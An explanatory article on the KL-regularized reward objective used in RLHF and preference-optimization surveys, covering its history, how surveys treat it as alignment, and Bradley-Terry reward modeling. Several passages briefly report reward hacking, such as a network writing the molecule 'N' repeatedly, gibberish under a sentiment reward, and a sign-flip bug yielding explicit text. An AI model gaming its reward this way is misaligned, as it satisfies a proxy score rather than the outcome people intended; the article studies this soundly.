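# Alignment as KL-regularized reward maximization: the definition used in preference-optimization surveys and what it assumes

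## The formula and the ideas behind it

In artificial intelligence research, alignment is the effort to make a system behave as people intend. In the technical literature on large language models, the word often has a narrower meaning. Surveys of training methods commonly treat alignment as a single optimization problem, in which the model is adjusted to give answers that score highly under a learned model of human preferences, with a penalty for drifting away from an earlier version of itself. The score is called the reward, and the earlier version is called the reference model. Drift is usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is why the problem is called KL-regularized reward maximization.

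The formula spread with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT and later ChatGPT. It fits on one line, but each symbol depends on a dataset, a trained network or an assumption about what people want.

### A language model as a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a complete response, written π(y|x) for a prompt x and response y, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trying actions and receiving rewards, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), an introduction for signal-processing researchers, treats the prompt as the situation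 and the response as the action. The policy π is then the language model, described only by the probabilities it gives to responses.

Pretraining on internet text teaches a model to predict what comes next on a web page, which is a different skill from answering a request. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the model better at answering requests by training it to give higher probability to good responses that people wrote for sample prompts. Developers then usually freeze a copy of the fine-tuned model to use as the reference policy, π_ref.

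Demonstrations are expensive, and training a model only to imitate them does little to make it improve on them. Developers therefore also collect preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label recording which one a rater preferred. Zeng and colleagues point out that these labels usually cost less, and that training against a score can produce better responses than the demonstrations contain.

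The pairs are used to train a reward model, which gives a single score, r(x, y), to a prompt and response together. The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs the score. Training pushes the score of the preferred response above the score of the rejected one. The method assumes that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores (the Bradley-Terry model), so adding the same number to every score doesn't change the predicted preferences.

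The last ingredient is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = sum over all responses y of π(y|x) · ln[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of each response's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference, weighted by the trained policy's probabilities. If the trained policy gives some response ten times as often as the reference did, the logarithm for that response is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the trained policy gives any probability to a response that the reference would never produce.

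### The three stages of RLHF

InstructGPT is the standard example of how these parts fit together. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues started from GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors to supply the human judgments.

The team used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, with responses written by the contractors, and 33,000 prompts for the reward model. For the reward model, the contractors ranked four to nine model responses to each prompt. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, so nine responses yield 36 comparisons. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when it was used to train a policy with 175 billion. Since the reward scores have no natural zero, the team shifted them so that the contractors' demonstrations scored zero on average.

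The last stage was reinforcement learning, which used 31,000 prompts without human labels. In each episode, the policy received a random customer prompt and wrote one response, which the reward model scored in place of human raters. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusted the policy in small steps, making responses that scored better than expected more likely. Developers can collect new comparisons of the improved policy's responses and repeat the process, though most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from the supervised models.

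*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same sequence but counts only reward modeling and policy optimization as the two stages of RLHF, treating supervised fine-tuning as preparation.

### The objective, term by term

The reinforcement learning stage aims at the following:

maximize over π:  E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E[ ] is an average over prompts from a fixed set and over the policy's responses to them, and the KL term is also averaged over the prompts. The goal is to find the policy whose responses score highest on average after subtracting β times the policy's divergence from the reference.

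"Maximize over π" means searching over distributions of answers. In practice, training searches over the weights of one neural network, which can represent only some of those distributions.

The fixed set of prompts, which many papers write as a subscript, determines how much each kind of request counts. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning prompts came from customers using OpenAI's Playground web interface, with a cap of 200 prompts per user. Contractors labeled 45.6% of the customer prompts used for the reward model as text generation and 3.5% as classification. With weights like these, a small gain in text generation can outweigh a large loss in classification. The set also doesn't depend on the policy, so a response never affects which prompt comes next.

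The expected reward is also an average, so it doesn't reflect how much the rewards vary. A policy whose answers always score 1 has the same expected reward as one whose answers score 0 half the time and 2 the other half.

The coefficient β sets how much reward the policy must gain to justify one nat of divergence. The same expression appears in neuroscience, where *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* models planning with reward minus a multiple of the KL divergence from a default policy. The paper describes how only the reward counts as the multiplier approaches zero and only the divergence counts as it grows without limit.

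A small example makes the trade concrete. Suppose that a prompt has just three possible answers.

| Answer | Probability under the reference | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 |

The reference model usually gives A, the lowest-reward answer, and rarely gives C, the highest-reward answer. We can compare two policies with β set to 1.

If training changes nothing, the expected reward is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5, the divergence is zero, and the objective is 0.5. If the policy instead always answers C, the expected reward rises to 2, the maximum for this prompt. But the policy now gives C ten times as often as the reference did, so the divergence is ln 10, about 2.30, and the objective is 2 − 2.30, or about −0.30. This policy therefore scores lower than the untrained one, even though its expected reward is four times as high.

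On reward alone, always answering C would win by 2 to 0.5, but with only the KL term, no policy could beat the reference. The ranking also depends on β. The C-only policy and the reference tie at β ≈ 0.65, and at β = 0.5 the C-only policy is ahead with a score of about 0.85. A policy that moves some probability from A to C but still gives all three answers some probability outscores both.

### Where the formula came from

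The expression is older than large language models, and its KL term has not always had the same purpose. It began in optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system, such as a robot arm, to minimize a total penalty. These problems are usually hard to solve because the number of possible states is enormous. Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* considers a system that moves at random when left alone, and penalizes the controller for the KL divergence between the steered motion and the free motion. This choice makes the minimization convex and gives the optimal controls analytically once the value of each state is known. Todorov later interpreted the divergence as a measure of how "large" an action is.

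Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, wrote the total cost as the divergence from the free dynamics plus the expected cost of the states visited, and derived an exact solution. Their problem becomes the RLHF objective with β = 1 if the cost is negative reward and the free dynamics are a language model. The penalty in these papers represented the effort of control. It was attractive largely because it made the problem tractable, and nobody included it to guard against errors in the costs.

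Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) introduced that worry in *Sequence Tutor*, which applied KL control to networks that generate sequences. They trained a network on melodies from 30,000 songs, then rewarded it for following hand-written rules of composition, such as staying in key and not repeating one note too often. They regarded the rules as an incomplete measure of a good melody, so they used the KL penalty to preserve what else the network had learned from real songs. The share of notes in excessively repeated passages fell from 63.3% to nearly zero, and listeners preferred the new melodies. The team reported the penalty weight that produced the melodies they thought sounded best.

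They also valued the penalty for keeping the output varied, and a line of algebra shows why it does so:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + E[ ln π_ref(y|x) ]

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, which is larger when the policy spreads its probability over many answers. The other term is larger when the policy picks answers that are likely under the reference. Subtracting the KL divergence therefore rewards both behaviors.

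The same paper contains an early example of reward gaming. In an experiment with drug-like molecules, the network could score well by repeatedly writing the one-letter molecule "N" or by writing an implausibly long chain of carbon atoms, so the team added penalties by hand to prevent this. Jaques and another group of colleagues then applied the method to conversation in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), with a reward computed from signs that people were responding well to a chatbot. The models with KL control kept to plausible language and became more polite and cheerful.

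Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, credited this line of work for the constraint and combined it with a pretrained language model, GPT-2, and a reward model trained on human choices. They gave each response the reward r(x, y) − β · ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], whose average is the objective above. They listed three purposes for the KL term. It acts as an entropy bonus, and it keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, since the reward model was trained on samples from the original language model. In their tasks of continuing a story in a given style, the term was also part of the task definition, because raters judged the style and they relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic.

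Their samples support this last purpose best. With a sentiment classifier as the reward and no penalty, the model produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Replacing the penalty with a plain entropy bonus produced similar gibberish, so the text had to be kept close to ordinary English, not just varied. A coding bug showed even more clearly that the KL term kept the text fluent, while the reward alone determined whether the content was good. The bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model still wrote fluent text but was now trained to produce what raters disliked most. Because the instructions told raters to mark down sexually explicit passages, the model soon wrote nothing else.

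In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) kept two of the three purposes. They describe the term as an entropy bonus that deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and as a way to keep the policy near the outputs that the reward model saw in training. They no longer list coherence as a separate purpose, plausibly because their raters compared whole summaries for overall quality, so an incoherent summary would already receive a low reward. They also changed the reference model. Ziegler's team had used a model of general text or fiction, whereas Stiennon's used one already fine-tuned to summarize Reddit posts, so staying close to the reference now meant staying close to a model that could already do the task competently.

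In InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues kept only one of the earlier reasons for the KL penalty. They applied it at each token to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model, where further gains in the learned score no longer bring better answers. They also found that reinforcement learning made the model worse at several public language benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation. Raising the penalty coefficient β reduced reward substantially and still did not fully restore performance on the two reading-comprehension benchmarks they used as a test. They got better results by adding a term to the objective that rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary pretraining text.

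OpenAI therefore trained InstructGPT to maximize an objective with three terms, a reward, a KL penalty and a pretraining term. Contractors preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter version more often than those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger, and this success made the method a template for the field. The template left out the pretraining term, and both Zeng and colleagues and Liu and colleagues state the objective with only the reward and the KL penalty.

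## How technique surveys turn alignment into this formula

Surveys of alignment training now share the two-term objective as a starting point. Six surveys published between July 2024 and October 2026 all state it, and each opens with a broader aim than reward.

*A Comprehensive Survey of LLM Alignment Techniques* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2024), written for Salesforce, compares 33 methods. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also covers models that produce images and speech. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and a survey by Liu and colleagues focus on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) try to reduce the many methods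 to a few design choices. Zeng and colleagues, in an article accepted by IEEE Signal Processing Magazine, derive the objective from economic models of choice.

| Survey | Stated aim | What the reward stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | To "align LLMs with human values" | A score for a prompt and response |
| Winata and colleagues | Output that people prefer and that is safe | How preferable an output is |
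| Xiao and colleagues | Models that follow the user's intentions and stay "helpful, honest, and harmless" | The response's alignment with human preferences |
| Liu and colleagues | Human values, meaning helpful, harmless and honest output | How well a response satisfies human preference |
| Raheja and Pochhi | "safe and beneficial AI deployment" | A number for each response, which serves as a proxy |
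| Zeng and colleagues | Outcomes the user intends or prefers, without deception or manipulation | An estimate of a hidden signal that reflects human values |

### From human values to a score

The stated aim of alignment can change even within one survey. Wang and colleagues refer to human expectation in their abstract, human values and preferences in their introduction, and user intent when they explain InstructGPT. These aims can conflict. Their example of an undesired response is instructions for breaking the law, which may be what the user intended to get.

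A training objective needs one quantity to maximize, and several of the surveys arrive at one by first blaming bad behavior on the existing objective. Xiao and colleagues say that next-token prediction, the pretraining task, is misaligned with the goal of following instructions helpfully and safely. Winata and colleagues see a similar mismatch after supervised fine-tuning, between imitating demonstrations and the "ultimate target" of outputs that people judge to be good. If the existing objective is the problem, replacing it with a better one seems the natural solution.

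Nobody knows how to write ethical principles as a formula. Liu and colleagues argue that fixed rules and curated examples generalize poorly across contexts and as norms change, so developers should optimize for human feedback instead. They describe RLHF as "translating subjective human preferences into an objective reward signal". The signal is objective only in the sense that the reward model returns the same number every time it scores the same response. In InstructGPT, that number still reflected the contractors' judgments.

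The surveys introduce the equation after replacing values with preferences and preferences with scores, so it needs little explanation. Wang and colleagues present it as the objective of reinforcement learning, and Winata and colleagues give it as the last stage of a pipeline they credit to Ziegler's team.

### What drops out along the way

Zeng and colleagues begin with the most demanding aim of the six. They write that alignment, loosely speaking, is a guarantee that a system will produce outcomes its user intends or prefers, "without undesirable side effects or behaviors such as deception or manipulation". In the next paragraph, which begins "More technically", they turn to adjusting a base model with additional feedback.

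The survey later states the alignment problem in a box: given a dataset of demonstrations and preferences, how can developers train a model whose outputs align with human values, ethical principles and intended uses? This uses the word "align" to explain alignment, so it doesn't make the aim any clearer. It does set the starting point, though, by taking the data as given.

The objective that follows has no term for deception, manipulation or side effects. Two responses with the same score and the same change in probability relative to the reference model count equally, even if one misleads the user. Deception counts against a response only if raters notice it and the reward model learns to score it lower, or if the reference model already tends to avoid it. So the guarantee in the opening paragraph depends on what raters can detect and how the reference model already behaves.

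The derivation makes this narrowing easy to miss. Zeng and colleagues take the expression from the theory of choice, where it describes how people choose. People who face the same options repeatedly do not always pick the same one. One explanation is that they maximize expected reward minus a cost, which may represent a limited capacity to process information or a dislike of ambiguity. If the cost is β times the KL divergence from a default way of choosing, the expression has exactly the form of the RLHF objective.

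Zeng and colleagues then apply this expression to the language model, as the quantity that training should maximize. Later they apply it to people again, treating an expert's demonstrations as the choices of someone who maximizes an unknown reward in this way. They therefore use the same expression to describe how people choose and to prescribe how a model should answer. Evidence that it describes people accurately would not justify training a model to maximize it. For example, if people choose inconsistently because their attention is limited, that is no reason for a language model to stay close to its reference.

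Xiao and colleagues make a similar shift in their list of symbols, where they describe r(x, y) as the reward model that "quantifies the alignment of the response y with human preferences". Taken literally, this makes the expected reward the policy's average alignment, so any training that raises it makes the model more aligned. But their loss only trains the reward model to predict which of two responses a rater preferred, which doesn't establish how well its scores generalize to other responses.

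Xiao and colleagues recognize the gap between the reward and the actual objective. They define reward hacking as achieving a high reward without meeting the actual objective, and reward misspecification as the failure of a single score to fully represent human preferences. Both definitions require a standard of success other than the reward.

### Definition, model or description

An author who writes down this equation could be offering it as a definition of alignment, a model, or a description of training. If it is a definition, then whichever of two policies has the higher value is more aligned. If it is a model, it represents something else and could do so well or badly. If it is a description, it only describes what a stage of training computes.

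These claims differ in what they imply about a policy that reaches the maximum but is still misaligned. If the formula is a definition of alignment, no such policy can exist. If it is a model, such a policy would reveal an error in the model. If it is only a description, it doesn't settle whether such a policy could exist.

None of the six surveys consistently treats the formula as a definition. Wang and colleagues mainly describe it as part of reinforcement learning, one of their four topics. They point out that the original version did not account for answer length, although language models used as evaluators tend to favor wordy answers. Winata and colleagues also describe the formula, writing that preference tuning "can be formulated as a RL problem" and giving an equation that summarizes what earlier teams did.

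Raheja and Pochhi come closest in form, with a numbered definition titled "KL-Regularized Reward Maximization". But they are defining "the RLHF objective", so this again describes a training step. They also call the learned reward a proxy that training can exploit. In their discussion of open problems, they write that "Real alignment involves multiple objectives", and that these may conflict.

The other three surveys treat the formula as a model of alignment, and Zeng and colleagues do so most clearly. They warn in their conclusion that models can find shortcuts to a high reward "without genuinely improving response alignment", which would be a contradiction if the formula defined alignment. They also compare alignment to recovering a sharp image from a blurred one, with human feedback as a noisy measurement of a hidden reward. This comparison allows for measurement error but still assumes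 that the hidden quantity is a reward, with one number for each response.

Xiao and colleagues also belong here because of their account of reward hacking, despite the way they explain the reward. Liu and colleagues are harder to classify. They write that DPO "reframes alignment as a supervised learning problem", and they list reward hacking among the challenges of optimization, as if a better optimizer might fix it, though it would more likely exploit a flawed reward more thoroughly. But they also review work on mislabeled pairs and on annotators who disagree. In both cases the data misrepresent what people want, so Liu and colleagues must have some standard beyond the data in mind.

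How researchers test their models also counts against reading the formula as a definition. If the formula defined alignment, the obvious measure of success would be the value of the objective. Zeng and colleagues instead point to win rates, the share of comparisons in which human raters or another language model prefer the trained model's answer. In an experiment they cite, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, and judged the rest ties. Because a win rate still measures preference, it can reveal a faulty reward model more easily than a faulty preference.

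### Sorting methods by the parts of the formula

Most of the surveys use the formula's parts to organize the field. Wang and colleagues classify 33 methods on 13 axes: four for the reward model, three for feedback, four for reinforcement learning and two for optimization. One axis is whether the labels come from people or from an AI, and another is whether the method needs a reference model.

One axis records the type of divergence. Of the 33 methods, 28 have the entry "KL", four (ORPO, SimPO, RRHF and PRO) have no entry, and the remaining paper compares several divergences.

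The figure of 28 is slightly too high because it includes two methods that don't use a reference model, SLiC-HF and CPO. Wang and colleagues themselves mark SLiC-HF as having no reference model, and the loss that Liu and colleagues print for it contains no reference policy. Xiao and colleagues explain that CPO removes the reference model. Without these two methods, the count is 26.

The formula also requires a reward for each individual response, and only 22 of the 33 methods have entries for both this kind of reward and KL. Three of the others use Nash learning. They model which of two responses people would prefer, rather than scoring each response separately, and look for a policy that no other policy can beat on average. Wang and colleagues count all 33 methods as alignment techniques, but a third of them would be excluded if the formula were their definition of alignment.

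Liu and colleagues say they derived their four categories from components of the DPO loss, which contains the preference pairs, the policy, the reference policy and β. The first category, data strategy, covers the preference pairs. Learning framework covers how the policy learns from them, for instance from a fixed dataset or from fresh responses. Constraint mechanism covers the reference policy and the divergence. The fourth category, model property, includes traits such as a tendency to write long answers, and it matches no term in the loss.

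Liu and colleagues open their survey by explaining human values as helpful, harmless and honest output, which makes harmlessness part of what alignment means. In their taxonomy, however, harmlessness is an addition that some methods make. It appears as a "safety constraint", one of three subdivisions of the constraint mechanism, where they remark that traditional alignment algorithms often fail to address safety. Honesty has no main division of its own.

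Raheja and Pochhi classify methods along three axes: how a method relates rewards to preferences, how it controls deviation from the reference, and whether it learns from fixed or fresh data. They call this scheme predictive because they hold that particular combinations of choices cause particular failures. Their treatment of mode collapse, in which a model's answers lose their variety, casts doubt on that claim. They attribute it to overly strong KL penalties in the introduction, but to weak regularization in their table of failures, where they recommend a stronger penalty. The scheme may still be convenient for classifying methods, but these two explanations imply opposite changes to β.

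The research questions that Xiao and colleagues use as headings also mostly follow the formula. They cover the implicit reward, the form of feedback, the KL penalty and reference model, and online training. Two others cover reward hacking and the "alignment tax" (a loss of other abilities after preference training), which are problems that can arise when a model is trained on the objective.

Winata and colleagues depart furthest from the formula. They sort techniques by how the methods sample data and at what level they assign rewards, but also by language and medium. Of the more than 50 methods in their table, only four have a mark for any language other than English, which a classification by loss function would not show.

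The formula also seems to influence which methods count as alignment. Zeng and colleagues include rule-based reinforcement learning, in which an automatic check of the answer replaces the reward model. They reproduce the scoring scheme from an attempt to replicate DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason through problems. A response earns 2 points if its answer fully matches the known one, loses 1.5 for a partial mismatch, and loses 2 if the answer is missing or unreadable. It also gains or loses a point depending on its format.

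This score doesn't use human preferences between responses. The training aims to make the model better at mathematics and programming, which is a different goal from aligning it with human values and ethical principles. It is most likely called alignment because it still maximizes a reward, so it fits the same equation with a different r.

### The case for a shared formula

Survey authors would probably reply that they use the equation because it makes methods comparable, and that they never meant it to settle what alignment is. This is a good defense. Raheja and Pochhi complain of an "embarrassment of riches", with dozens of named methods and little guidance on when to use which. If two methods treat the same objective differently, a reader can see which assumption separates them.

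The best example is from Zeng and colleagues, who set up one problem that fits a reward to both demonstrations and preference pairs, with weight γ on the demonstrations and α on the pairs. The policy must maximize the KL-regularized objective for that reward. Setting γ to zero gives ordinary RLHF. Dropping the optimality requirement and training the policy directly gives a published method called Regularized Preference Optimization. The derivation shows that the loss functions differ by a weight and a constraint, though they look unrelated when written separately.

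The KL divergence also gives researchers a common scale for comparing methods. Xiao and colleagues report that Tang and colleagues compared online and offline methods at the same divergence from the reference model and found that the online methods generally performed better. If the divergences had differed, a gap in quality might only have shown that one model had moved further from the reference model.

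The surveys use the same equation but organize the field differently. Liu and colleagues object that Wang and colleagues' categories overlap, since reinforcement learning is itself a form of optimization. They also object that Xiao and colleagues' separate research questions obscure the connections between methods.

Comparing methods that all optimize the formula also cannot show whether it has the right terms. Raheja and Pochhi compile results for Llama 3 8B on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers and scores are corrected for length. The model scored 25.1% after DPO, 28.4% after PPO and 31.5% after SimPO, which uses no reference model. These figures are weak evidence that SimPO is better. Raheja and Pochhi credit the PPO result to the InstructGPT paper, which appeared two years before Llama 3, so it is unclear whether the numbers come from comparable experiments.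 But ranking SimPO against the other methods requires a standard other than the KL-regularized objective, because SimPO does not try to maximize that objective.

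## How comparisons between answers become a reward

Raters choose between answers rather than scoring them. Developers work backward from these choices to scores r(x, y) that could have produced them, and the objective maximizes those scores. The reasoning is easiest to follow if one idealized rater makes every choice, which sets aside disagreement between raters.

### Fitting scores to choices

In symbols, the Bradley-Terry model is:

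P(y_1 preferred to y_2) = σ( r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2) ),  where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, a procedure called maximum likelihood. In practice, they train the reward model to minimize the following loss, where y_w is the preferred answer in each pair and y_l is the rejected one:

loss(r) = − average over pairs of ln σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

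| Gap between the two scores | Chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring answer | Loss if the rater does | Loss if the rater doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

The loss is small when the reward model scores the preferred answer much higher than the rejected one, and it grows almost in proportion to the gap between the scores when the model ranks them the wrong way round.

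If the rater saw the same pair 100 times and chose A over B 73 times, the best-fitting gap would be ln(73/27), or about 1. If the rater chose A all 100 times, no finite gap would be best, because widening it would always reduce the loss. Real data rarely include such repetitions. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out that developers typically have only N/2 comparisons for N answers, while estimating N separate scores requires at least on the order of N log N comparisons. They contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, which had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models.

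Reward modeling works with so little data because one network computes every score from the text. A choice between two answers also shifts the scores of other answers that the network represents similarly. A 73% preference predicted by a reward model is therefore usually an extrapolation from other pairs, because nobody has measured how often one answer in that pair is preferred. Sun and colleagues prove that the estimated score differences approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate if the Bradley-Terry model holds, the true reward varies smoothly, and training comes close to the best fit.

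### Where the logistic curve comes from

Zeng and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model from random utility theory, which attributes inconsistent choices to errors in how people perceive the options. The rater perceives each answer's score plus a random error, r(x, y) + ε(y), and picks the answer with the higher total. The errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of a value below t is exp(−e^(−t)).

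Let Δ be the score gap r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2). If the error on y_1 happens to equal t, the rater prefers y_1 whenever the error on y_2 is below t + Δ. Averaging the chance of this over all values of t, and substituting u = e^(−t), gives the logistic curve:

P = ∫ e^(−t) exp(−e^(−t)) · exp(−e^(−(t+Δ))) dt = ∫₀^∞ e^(−u(1 + e^(−Δ))) du = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

The choice of the Gumbel distribution is largely a convention. Gaussian errors would give the Thurstone model of 1927 instead, and Sun and colleagues attribute the preference for Bradley-Terry to mathematical convenience and a better empirical fit. The two models give similar probabilities for close pairs. If we scale the Gaussian errors so that the rater still picks the better answer 73% of the time at a gap of 1, the rater picks it 89% of the time at a gap of 2, compared with 88% under Bradley-Terry. The models differ more when one answer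 is far better. At a gap of 4, the rater picks the worse answer 1.8% of the time under Bradley-Terry and 0.7% under the Gaussian model.

### What the model requires of the rater

Preferences must be complete, meaning that the rater can rank any two answers or judge them equally good. Someone might be unable to do either with a blunt, accurate answer and a kind, vague one. A forced choice still produces a label, which training treats as evidence about the scores. When raters can declare a tie, developers typically discard it or give it a neutral label, according to *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of the forms that feedback can take.

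Preferences must also be transitive, so a rater who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Under Bradley-Terry, the strength of that last preference is fixed by the other two, because score gaps add up. If the rater chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each gap is about 1, so the gap between A and C is about 2 and the rater must choose A over C 88% of the time. A rater who did so only 60% of the time would still have a consistent ranking but would violate the model.

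A further requirement is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that adding a third option leaves the odds between the first two unchanged. Near-duplicate answers can violate this requirement. Suppose a prompt asks for vacation ideas, and the rater prefers the coast to the mountains 70% of the time. Given one mountain answer and three almost identical coastal answers, the rater still picks the coast 70% of the time, so each coastal answer gets about 23% of the choices and the mountain answer gets 30%. The multi-option version of Bradley-Terry makes each answer's share proportional to e^r, so it would give the mountain answer the highest score even though the rater usually prefers the coast.

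*RLHF and IIA* (2023) reports a reversal of this kind. A large majority of annotators preferred GPT-4's responses to GPT-3.5's, whether training queries contained two responses or four. The learned reward scored GPT-4's responses higher when it was trained on queries with two responses, but scored GPT-3.5's higher when the queries had four.

InstructGPT's practice of breaking rankings into pairs avoids the split vote, because each coastal answer is compared with the mountain answer separately. But near-duplicates can also cause problems in pairwise comparisons. Suppose a rater is evenly divided between a mountain answer and a coastal answer with a spelling mistake. Shown the coastal answer with and without the mistake, the rater picks the corrected version 95% of the time, since nothing else differs. Under the model, this implies a reward gap of ln 19, or about 2.9, so the corrected version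 should also beat the mountain answer 95% of the time. But fixing one word would barely affect a choice between the coast and the mountains. The prediction is wrong because the model assumes that each answer has an independent error, while the rater's mood about beaches affects both coastal answers.

Finally, the errors must have the same typical size for every pair. If a rater's errors are typically twice as large for long proofs as for jokes, the same difference in quality produces half the gap in fitted reward for the proofs.

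*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports how often 10 participants repeated their choices when they judged the same pairs again after three days. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. A rater who picks the better answer with probability p each time would repeat their earlier choice with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 68% agreement corresponds to a p of 80%, or a reward gap of about 1.4. When participants had first called one answer only slightly better, they repeated the choice in 17 of 29 cases. The sample is small, but this is consistent with Bradley-Terry, which predicts that raters waver most over close answers. It doesn't show that the errors are always the same size, since raters could reverse a choice because the answers were close or because they were careless.

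### What the comparisons leave open

Developers can add a constant to every score without changing the predicted choices, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so they can add any function of the prompt, c(x), to the reward. Zeng and colleagues point out that the reward that maximizes the likelihood is therefore not unique unless the score of one reference answer is known. An answer to a cooking question that scores higher than an answer to a legal question isn't necessarily better, and even the top-scoring answer to a prompt may be bad.

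Adding c(x) to the reward does not change which policy maximizes the KL-regularized objective. Because the prompts are fixed, it changes the objective by the same amount for every policy.

Sun and colleagues suggest also comparing answers to different prompts, which would put all the scores on a common scale. In their experiments, this produced better reward models, especially when the two answers to a single prompt were very similar. But their labels came from an existing reward model that already scored every answer on one scale, whereas a human rater may have no clear preference between a good recipe and good tax advice.

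The scale of the reward depends on the assumed errors. If u is how good the rater finds each answer and s is the size of the rater's errors, the rater prefers the first answer with probability σ((u_1 − u_2)/s). We can therefore estimate u/s from the choices, but not u or s separately. Assuming standard Gumbel errors sets s to 1, so the fitted reward measures quality in units of the rater's own noise. With s fixed, only the reward's zero point is arbitrary, because preferences depend only on differences. Raheja and Pochhi call the reward "scale-free" for this reason, but doubling every score would turn a predicted 73% into 88%, which the data could rule out.

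The scale of the rewards matters because the best policy depends only on r/β. Multiplying both the reward and β by the same number just multiplies the whole objective. In the earlier example, the three answers had rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β at 1, always giving C scored −0.30, compared with 0.5 for the untrained reference. A rater with the same opinions but errors half as large would produce rewards of 0, 2 and 4. With β still at 1, always giving C would score 4 − 2.30 = 1.70, compared with 1.0 for the reference, so the ranking of the two policies would reverse.

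How consistently a rater notices a difference is a poor guide to how much it matters, even if noisy choices are weaker evidence and so should arguably move the policy less. Suppose a rater prefers an answer without a typo 95% of the time, but prefers an answer without a subtle dosage error only 60% of the time, because the error is hard to spot. The fitted gaps are about 2.9 and 0.4, so the reward gives the typo about seven times as much weight as the dosage error.

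### Whether real judgments fit

People's preferences are mostly transitive in the simple settings that psychologists study. In *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, 94 students compared motives in pairs and could call two equally important. About 60% of the students never violated transitivity, and the average violation rate was 4%, compared with about 50% expected from random answers. The review *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* also describes violations as relatively scarce.

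Comparing long answers is harder than comparing motives. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found high rates of inconsistency in human judgments of complex, high-quality responses. However, different people judged each pair in its original and reversed order, so the result mixes individual inconsistency with disagreement between annotators.

Counting cycles, in which a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, cannot settle the matter either. A rater who flipped coins would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, and even one who followed Bradley-Terry exactly, with reward gaps of 1 between neighboring answers, would do so in about 13%. In their commentary *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) criticized an earlier study on similar grounds, because its index of intransitivity was not based on a model of choice. They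 reclassified its participants using tests that allow for variable behavior.

Many preference labels now come from language models, which produce cycles at different rates. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) had models judge long answers to questions and found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found rates of 4% to 8% for GPT-4-Turbo and 21% to 23% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, the latter close to what coin flipping would produce. GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when the answers came from models of similar quality. Both teams used a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so chance explains less here than it would for people.

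Transitivity is also distinct from accuracy. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that judges that reasoned step by step before comparing two answers were more accurate but less transitive.

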